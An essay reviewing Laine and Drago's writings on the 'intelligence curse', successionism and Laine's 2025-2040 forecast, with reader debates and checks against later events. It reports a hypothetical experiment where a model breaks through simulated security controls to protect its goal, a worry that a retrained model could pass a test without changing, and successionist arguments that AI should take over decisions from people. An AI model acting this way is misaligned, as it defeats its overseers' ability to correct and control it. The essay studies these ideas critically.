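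*Liberalism Forever* (2026) gives institutions much more of the credit. It argues that the early industrial nations were already liberal, and that their institutions helped to produce industry and steered them away from its worst outcomes. Property rights and freedom of contract encouraged growth, and democracy then built welfare states for people whom growth would have left behind. This account explains the industrial period about as well as Morris's. Because industry needed educated workers, liberal institutions and economic incentives mostly favored the same outcomes, so the period can't show which would prevail if they conflicted.

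Laine concedes that an elite's self-image can restrain it, and gives the British turn against slavery as an example. One LessWrong reader went further and objected to Drago's claim that powerful actors don't care about people out of goodness. The reader argued that few legislators would kill someone for $400, even if the victim neither voted nor paid taxes and there were no consequences.

Other participants replied that legislators are much more willing to do harm from a distance than directly. An expanded American child tax credit lifted 3.7 million children out of poverty in 2021, but Congress failed to renew it and child poverty rose sharply the next year. Conscience seems to prevent direct cruelty more reliably than it prevents cuts to payments, and people without work would depend on those payments.

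### Whether AI is like oil

An oil field keeps most of its value if its owner does nothing. One reader of Drago's essay argued that an AI company would not, because a rival may release something stronger or cheaper at any time. AI companies would have to spend everything on staying ahead, so nobody could live on the income. The reader thought this might be even worse for ordinary people, since owners content to live on their income might at least leave them some land to grow food on.

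Drago told another reader that he was comparing incentives, not claiming that AI would literally behave like a resource. His comparison doesn't depend on any particular company staying rich, because a government could tax whichever company was ahead and still have little reason to educate its citizens. The incentive might be stronger than with oil in one respect. Saudi Arabia is trying to develop other industries partly because demand for oil may fall, and the series predicts no similar limit on AI.

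Some people hope that AI will end competition between states. Drago and Laine agree that great wealth would soften the effects of this competition, but they see no natural limit to greed or rivalry. They also agree that a single power could end the competition by taking over the world, but nobody could correct that power if it became corrupt. AI might also help by providing better ways to cooperate, but Drago and Laine expect it to replace workers first.

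Several LessWrong readers thought the series focused on the wrong danger. One argued that an AI able to do every job could also do the jobs of weapons developers. This reader expected companies to build superintelligence without understanding it and thought it would kill everyone, so they found it hard to worry about employment. They complained that the series seemed to avoid mentioning extinction.

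Laine replied that the series was mainly for people outside LessWrong, and that the risk of catastrophe was enough to justify its safety proposals. He agreed that if a misaligned superintelligence killed everyone in 2027, the intelligence curse would never happen. If everyone wasn't killed, people could still face a coup, or states that fought one another with AI and cared little about the people caught between them. He thought somebody should work on those dangers too.

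Another reader thought economic pressure was too slow to matter much, and that people were more likely to lose control through AI-assisted coups, propaganda or lobbying. Laine answered that coups and lobbying become easier once people have lost their economic importance. He admitted that the series has little on propaganda and culture. He also agreed that a fast takeoff, in which AI goes quickly from roughly human level to far beyond it, could leave one power in charge and call for different strategies. The pair expect a slower takeoff, partly because robots will take time to build.

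### Keeping people useful

*The Intelligence Curse* proposes three remedies: avert, diffuse and democratise. The first is to avert catastrophes by making the world harder to attack, for example with better defences against cyberattacks and biological threats. This would also weaken the argument that a few people must control all AI because it is so dangerous.

They want to diffuse AI by building tools that add to people's abilities, and later by giving individuals AIs that serve them directly. Workshop Labs, with its private AIs, was their attempt at this. They also want institutions that stay tied to human needs even when incentives change. Laine has since suggested using AI agents to negotiate on behalf of groups now too large or scattered to organise.

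One reader found it hard to think of any technology that would keep people economically relevant. Another participant replied that it would have to be something like a brain extension that could never work by itself. This is a serious problem for the second remedy, because a tool makes its user valuable only while the user adds something the tool lacks, and labour-replacing AI would by definition leave almost nothing to add. Diffusion might still give people time to secure ownership or political rights, which could outlast their economic usefulness.

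Spreading powerful AI could also spread the ability to make weapons. Drago and Laine propose building defences as well, so their plan depends on defences improving at least as fast as access expands. If they don't, each new release would strengthen the case for the central control that Drago and Laine want to avoid.

Laine returned to the distribution of power in *The Technology of Liberalism*, published around the turn of 2026. He contrasts two simplified moral views that he thinks explain modern moral progress. Utilitarianism seeks the greatest good for the greatest number. Liberalism gives each person a sphere of freedom, such as control over their body and property, and accepts whatever follows as long as nobody violates another person's sphere. Laine argues that ordinary people have historically done better or worse depending on whether the technology most important to national power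 spread control or concentrated it.

A reader of *The Technology of Liberalism* agreed with most of this, but objected that nobody yet knows how to make an AI reliably value any particular thing. Giving everyone an AI would do little for human freedom if the AIs didn't serve their users.

A different reader had asked Drago whether AIs should serve human owners at all. The reader argued that if the curse comes from powerful people giving AI orders, it might be better to build an AI with good values and let it take over. Drago doubted that companies would buy an AI that refused to help them concentrate power. Laine spent much of 2026 explaining why he wouldn't want an AI with good values to rule even if someone built one.

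### The case for a successor

The result was Laine's *Alignment & Succession* (2026), four posts totalling about 19,000 words. Going by Reletter, the first two appeared around June and the last two around September. In the series, Laine argues against successionism, the view that AI should replace humans, either entirely or as decision-makers. He credits the name to Andrew Critch. He thinks successionists are few but increasingly influential among people close to AI development.

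Laine separates two versions of successionism. Control successionism holds that AI should steer the future instead of people. He doesn't object to using AI to improve government, only to people no longer making the fundamental choices. Experiential successionism holds that a universe containing only AIs could be better than one with people in it, because the AIs' experiences could matter as much or more.

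Daniel Faggella has written at length in favour of a "Worthy Successor" to humanity. He argues that consciousness may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe, and compares it to a flame and humanity to the torch now carrying it. If AI could carry the flame much further and have far richer experiences, he thinks it would be parochial to insist that the future belong to humans. He calls the ultimate good "potentia" and considers permanent human rule a fantasy.

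Some of Laine's readers defended milder versions. One imagined a future person who knows a wise, kind and poetic AI and would rather leave the world to it than to biological children. Another felt no closer to humans living 10,000 years from now than to the AIs that might live instead, and expected to share values with neither. A third read Faggella as asking what kind of process should govern the future, without assuming that AIs must replace people.

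Laine replies that successionists replace things people value with an abstract quantity and try to maximise it. Suppose the quantity is complexity. One measure, Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that could produce a thing. Random noise scores highest, because no program that produces it is much shorter than the noise itself. Other measures favour a dispersed cloud of gas or a universe frozen at absolute zero. He suspects that "intelligence" seems safer only because nobody has defined it precisely enough to work out what absurd outcome would maximise it.

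He makes the same point with a parable about someone who wants to replace a forest with plastic plants that are greener and more varied. However many good qualities designers give the plants, a visitor who loves real forests has lost something. A reader objected that plastic was a poor idea of a better forest, and described one with redwood-sized trees, some bearing peaches, glowing mushrooms to light the paths, and no mosquitoes.

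The reader's forest is appealing because a person would choose it after imagining a walk there. The example therefore answers Laine's suggestion that improvement must be fake, but it doesn't show that anyone should give up the power to choose. Faggella's argument about experience is harder to dismiss this way. If AIs could have better experiences than people, those experiences wouldn't be worthless just because "complexity" is a flawed measure.

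Laine and Jan Kulveit also try to explain why the idea attracts people. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Kulveit argues that it relieves the distress of watching AI become more dangerous by presenting humanity's replacement as desirable, heroic or inevitable. Laine blames several habits of thought, though he doesn't offer this history as a refutation. The habits include a preference for impersonal procedures over human judgement and a near-religious love of mathematical perfection, which he admits to sharing.

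### Why people should keep the final say

In the second post, Laine says people use "aligned" for two standards. An AI meets the lower one if it follows instructions and doesn't go rogue, and the higher one if people could trust it to make the big decisions in their place. Laine thinks the higher standard is extremely demanding, because after a permanent handover the AI would have to get every big decision right, and nobody could overrule it.

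A critic replied that keeping people in charge may be the more dangerous choice. The critic argued that democracies are safe from coups partly because leaders need workers and soldiers, who would resist one. An AI army has to obey someone, and if that is the president, the president can seize power. If the army needs the approval of three officials, the three can agree to share power. The critic suggested giving control of the army to AIs that sincerely believe in democracy, and then asked why corrupt politicians should keep making the laws.

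Laine agreed that the problem was real and called it perhaps the most important hard problem in the world. He suggested that citizens might be able to withdraw support from leaders at any time, or that thousands of county militias might replace one national army and coordinate through AI. But he admitted that spreading out military power might leave a country unable to compete.

Laine didn't think democratic robots would solve the problem either. Suppose the government changes the law on what counts as democracy. If the robots accept every change, the government can gradually lead them to accept tyranny. If they refuse, they have taken over lawmaking. Human soldiers could face the same conflict, but some Western armies have gone a century without seizing power. Laine can also guess what would horrify a soldier, because it would probably horrify him too. This argument is stronger against a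 handover soon than against one after AIs have built up a long record.

Laine's deeper reason is his belief, discussed in the third post, that moral knowledge begins with individual human experience. He argues that if mathematics seems beautiful, this is evidence that a mind contemplating mathematics has value, but not that mathematics would have value with no mind to appreciate it.

Laine asks whether an AI given the best values of 1750 would ever have objected to factory farming, or whether one from pre-Christian Rome could have introduced the virtues of love and mercy. He thinks moral progress requires new evidence from human minds as well as making existing beliefs consistent. An AI might be better than people at making beliefs consistent, but an AI ruler with fixed values would miss the new evidence.

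This argument is weaker if AIs have experiences, since they might then supply moral evidence too. Laine accepts that future AIs may be sentient and that people may treat them terribly. One reader worried that human control could cause them enormous suffering. That would be a reason to give AIs some protection or a voice, but it wouldn't by itself justify giving them the final say over people.

In the fourth post, *Toward a Future Sculpted by Human Wills*, Laine wants AI to question people's beliefs, help them work out what they want and carry it out, while people keep making the final judgements. In the world he and Drago described in 2025, people can still earn a living and displace those at the top, and nobody has a monopoly on AGI.

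Laine would consider letting AI permanently enforce a few very simple rules, such as making uranium disappear whenever someone tried to build a nuclear weapon with it. He wouldn't include property rights, even though he strongly supports them. Enforcing them permanently would also mean locking in the courts that interpret them, and cyborgs and digital minds will raise questions that no existing court has had to answer.

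## Laine's fiction about the coming decades

Laine fears making today's courts permanent, but in his comic story *Survival without dignity* (2024), the courts and planning rules save humanity. A man wakes in hospital in January 2045 after 21 years in a coma and is surprised that there are still people. A visitor called Anthony explains how the world got past the disasters the man had worried about.

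In Laine's fiction, AI has to wait for American work visas. People in love with their AI companions have persuaded the government to make AIs legal persons, and companies have moved their data centres to the United Arab Emirates. When AI starts taking jobs very quickly in 2027 and 2028, a political movement has it classed as an immigrant. The law allows 85,000 work visas a year, and an AI that does two people's jobs needs two visas, so AI can't raise productivity. Years later, a rogue superintelligence begins dismantling the planets for raw material. Its makers trained it to obey Californian law, so SpaceX builds holiday homes across the solar system, whose residents can object that dismantling the planets would spoil their view.

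The jokes depend on institutions keeping their power long after everyone has forgotten their purpose. Voters can still stop a technology that threatens their jobs, and even a superintelligence has to wait for planning permission. The capital essay predicts nearly the opposite, because rulers who didn't need people's work could ignore their objections. Nobody in the story gets better at preventing disasters. A pandemic kills 1.3 billion people in 2035 because governments did nothing to prepare after COVID.

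Laine published *A History of the Future, 2025-2040* in three parts in early 2025. It is a serious forecast written as history. He names companies, products and prices because he preferred concrete guesses to general remarks about trends.

### From cheap software to superhuman research

The early progress comes mainly from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task and training strengthens whatever led to success. As in the capital essay, AI improves fastest at tasks where answers are easy to check, such as coding and mathematics. By 2026, AI agents write a program, run the tests, check how it looks on screen and try again without help. By 2027, a simple app costs a few dollars and a particularly complicated one costs $100 to $10,000. Some high school students rebuild Windows in a month because they want one extra feature.

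By late 2027, $1 buys as much work as an outstanding engineer could do in a day in 2020, so investors care less about founders' technical talent. A rich person can start a hundred AI-run companies at once, each trying a slightly different idea, and expect a return a little above the stock market's. One of these companies might make money by getting caterers to compete for lunch contracts at a dozen Brazilian schools. These are the start-ups without founders that Laine predicted in the capital essay.

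AI companies also get alignment to work in these years, mostly through research on corrigibility, a model's willingness to let people correct or retrain it. By 2027 they can train a model either to give up its current goal or to keep it. Anthropic learns to change goals by editing a model's internal workings. In one experiment, a model pursues its goal of writing a sad novel so persistently that it breaks through simulated security controls to undo any cheerful changes. After researchers edit the model, it pursues the goal of writing a happy novel just as persistently.

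In Laine's account, by 2028 Anthropic has AIs that are superhuman at coding, mathematics and AI research, and it uses them to develop their successors. Progress is slower than in the intelligence explosion many people expect, in which each generation of AI builds a better one more quickly. New ideas still need testing in experiments that use a lot of computing power, and the AIs aren't vastly better than people at research taste, the sense of which experiments are worth running. The smarter models have even less effect on the economy, since simpler AI systems that follow fixed steps already do most routine office work.

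### Jobs that consist of approving what AI did

In Laine's story, most office workers keep their jobs after AI can do them. They work a few hours a day, attending a team meeting, checking on the AIs and approving decisions that the law or a contract requires a person to approve. Companies keep them because it's hard to tell whose knowledge still matters, mass layoffs bring online mobs and political trouble, and the companies are profitable anyway. Instead, companies stop hiring, which hurts the young, and replace foreign contractors with AI, which ends the growth of service exports from India and the Philippines.

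Scott Alexander thought these jobs were the most interesting idea in the scenario. In Astral Codex Ten's *Links For February 2025* (2025), he described a world with neither universal unemployment nor a UBI, where governments require humans "in the loop" on the pretext of safety. He compared the jobs to the "hereditary fiefdoms" of American dockworkers.

Alexander's summary fits Laine's Europe better than his America. The European Union passes a law of this kind in 2028, and by 2036 nearly everyone there lives on some state payment tied to elaborate bureaucratic duties. American voters reject the European approach in 2032, and the Republicans instead let people borrow money to buy robots and sell the robots' services in a small licensed territory. A man in Prescott, Arizona, might own ten plumbing robots and call himself a small-business owner while doing almost nothing himself. Well-connected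 families soon hold most of the licences, and marrying into one of these families becomes a common way to get ahead.

### The United States, China and everyone else

Robots do the work of about a billion people in 2035 and 4.5 trillion in 2040, doubling their capacity roughly every five months. The United States and China drive this growth because neither can risk letting the other get ahead. In 2034, the Chinese Communist Party tells citizens to accept stagnant living standards while it spends on robots. In 2037, the two countries launch projectiles at each other's unmanned factories on Mars. While the projectiles are still accelerating, AI diplomats agree to divide the solar system, and the projectiles are made to miss.

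Most other countries have no such bargaining power. In his self-review, written as L Rudolf L, Laine called inequality between states an underrated subject, and the scenario includes some of his bleakest guesses about it. India, Bangladesh and Brazil ban robots and neural networks. North Korea's rulers no longer need their people, so they let much of the population starve and sterilise nearly everyone else.

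This alarms the Chinese leadership into committing to keep at least a billion Han Chinese alive, free to have children, and at a decent standard of living. One LessWrong reader thought governments should make such promises now, while citizens can still demand them, and suggested an American constitutional amendment. Laine told another reader that both countries' leaders are restrained by their image of themselves, the same force he saw in Britain's turn against slavery. The scenario is therefore less mechanical than the intelligence curse, because powerful people keep some promises after they stop needing anyone, though only in countries with the right traditions and some luck.

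### Obedient AI without human control

By 2040 the AIs still do what their owners tell them, but people make almost no important decisions. Laine attributes this to selection. A thousand people give orders to a thousand obedient AIs. Some orders leave the person who gave them with more power and others with less, so the first kind has more influence on the next round. After many rounds, what fills the solar system depends mainly on what spreads fastest. The owners see their wealth rising and have no reason to stop a process they no longer understand.

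One reader replied that spreading slightly faster gives only a slight advantage, and that many values are compatible with spreading fast. A simple calculation supports this. Suppose one owner reinvests everything, while another gives 1% of their wealth to people after each doubling. After *n* doublings, the generous owner has 0.99ⁿ times as much as the rival. That is 77% after 26 doublings and 37% after 100, when the rival's wealth has grown about 10³⁰-fold. The calculation leaves out war, in which a small lead might let one owner take everything.

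Laine called it a good point but expected more intelligent competitors to leave less room for generosity. He could see a case for either ruthless competition or a permanent lock-in. The peace agreement in his scenario makes ruthless competition seem less likely. If AI diplomats can divide the solar system while weapons are in flight, they might also negotiate a limit on competition, provided somebody with power asked them to.

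### The assumption that alignment works

The ending makes sense only if AI obeys, and several readers doubted that part of the story. One thought the passage on corrigibility amounted to announcing "And here, corrigibility is solved." Another worried about how researchers would know whether retraining had worked. They might tell a retrained model that it was now free and see whether it went back to its old goal, but a model clever enough to recognise the test could pass it without having changed.

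Laine has noted that Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known writer on the danger of misaligned AI, considers corrigibility deeply unnatural, especially after researchers at Yudkowsky's institute failed to formalise it. Laine needs to assume that AI will be corrigible because he wants to show that obedient AI isn't enough, so the assumption serves his argument more than his forecast.

The method he imagined is also developing more slowly than in his scenario, where researchers can clearly explain much of what happens inside neural networks by 2027. Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) reported that Anthropic's team was moving away from seeking full explanations because they had proved difficult. The team was having more success translating a model's internal activity into text, but didn't consider such tools reliable enough to be a main safeguard.

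Laine expects AI to write safer code than people, but also to make older code much easier to attack. Mr Beastly's *An Alternate History of the Future, 2025-2040* argues that the internet might not survive the transition. At ten minutes per flaw, 100,000 chips could find and fix a million flaws in 100 minutes. Installing the fixes on every bank's old mainframe and every neglected device would take far longer, and attackers would have the same AI in the meantime. Mr Beastly describes two futures in which the human population is falling by 2040. In one, three cloud companies take over all online services, and in the other, countries cut their connections to one another.

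Events in 2026 gave this argument a small test. The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (October 2026) reported fixes for two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites. Researchers had found the flaws with the help of AI. Word leaked early, and the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation were among those that temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (December 2026). The delay in patching is evidently dangerous, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (October 2026) found no reports of mass exploitation by 26 October.

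### How fast intelligence could change the physical world

The main dispute over the scenario was about speed. A LessWrong commenter complained that AI progress seemed to slow down mysteriously around 2030. Laine answered that it doesn't slow down. AIs keep getting more intelligent, but people hardly notice because some experiments remain expensive and, by then, a lack of intelligence holds back almost nothing else.

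Another commenter accepted that AI research would have to wait for experiments, but still expected superintelligence less than a year after the point the scenario reaches in 2027 or 2028. The commenter also asked why AIs would still struggle with long, loosely defined tasks in 2031, arguing that since people learn to do such tasks within a lifetime, AI companies should be able to find some way to teach AIs to do them, even an inefficient one.

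In the scenario, self-copying factories are on course to cover Mars by 2055. How long this takes depends on how fast the factories can double. Mars has a surface of about 55 million square miles, so a factory complex of one square mile would have to double about 26 times. The critic thought one doubling a year was reasonable with technology a little better than today's, since a Tesla factory takes about a year to build and produces roughly its own weight in that time. At that rate, covering the planet would take 26 years. Grass and algae can double in a week or less, and machines that matched them would finish in six months.

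Laine's robots on Earth fall between the two. At their five-month rate, covering Mars would take about 11 years. So even his supposedly slow future is explosive by any historical standard, and the disagreement is about whether superhuman engineers could make industry grow as fast as grass. Plants show that such growth is physically possible, but industry also needs computer chips and permission to use land.

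According to Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion*, AI would probably begin by directing human workers, whose physical labour would still be useful when their thinking no longer was. Fully autonomous robot factories would come later. Laine's scenario has a similar order, with people moving from offices into manufacturing before robots replace them there too. Forethought thinks the shift to AI-directed human labour could in principle happen quite quickly, but that regulation and people's ability to adapt would affect the pace.

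*AI 2027*, the scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is much closer to the critic's view. Alexander, who helped write it, summarizes it in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. AI passes the human level in mid-2027, becomes superintelligent by early 2028 and automates most of the economy by about 2029. Misaligned AI could turn on people as early as 2030. If the AI is aligned, power passes by default to a few dozen technology magnates and officials, which Alexander calls "technofeudalism".

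Laine's elite of the late 2030s is fairly similar to that group, so the two scenarios agree more about who would benefit from advanced AI if it obeyed than about when it would arrive or whether it would obey. Alexander placed *AI 2027* at roughly the 80th percentile for speed. By the time the scenario was published, Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had moved from 2027 to 2028.

### Predictions for 2025 and 2026

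Laine correctly expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2026. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025.

He was also broadly right that employers would cut hiring before they laid off many workers. A study by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US found that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict, as Axios reported in *1m+ missing jobs* (November 2026). The study attributes the gap to people employers never hired, though it names AI only as a possible cause. Laine went further. In his story, employers almost stop hiring new software engineers in 2026, which these figures can't confirm.

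Laine's AI agents look too weak, because the best model of late 2026 in his scenario still has trouble planning and finishing long tasks. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures this ability by the time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for the tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025), METR put the longest horizon at about one hour and found that it had been doubling about every seven months. Even at that rate, it would reach eight hours, a full working day, by December 2026.

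Laine's forecast for chip exports was half right. He expected the Trump administration to stop Nvidia selling even older chips such as the H20 to China in 2025. The administration restricted those sales in April but agreed in July to let them resume.

### How far AI could speed up its own research

In the scenario, Anthropic's internal models make its staff 60% more productive by mid-2026, but the company doesn't seriously attempt self-improvement until 2028. That productivity gain would speed up research by less than 60%, because experiments also take time. Suppose staff work and experiments each take half of a project's time, one after the other. Making the staff 60% more productive cuts their work from 50% to about 31% of the original project time, so the project takes 81% as long and research goes about 23% faster. Even if staff work took no time at all, research would go only twice as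 fast, because the experiments would take as long as before.

The limit would be higher if smarter AIs chose better experiments and so needed fewer of them. Laine's slow takeoff therefore depends heavily on his guess that AI will be slow to acquire research taste.

In April, Kokotajlo (2026) wrote that the AI Futures Project was still adjusting its expectations about takeoff as evidence came in, and tentatively planned to publish updates every quarter.

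The researcher Ege Erdil has long expected a much slower transition than the one in *AI 2027*. Even if AI research accelerates as fast as Kokotajlo's group expects, a robot factory might still take a long time to build another, so Laine could be wrong about research and still be right about the physical economy.
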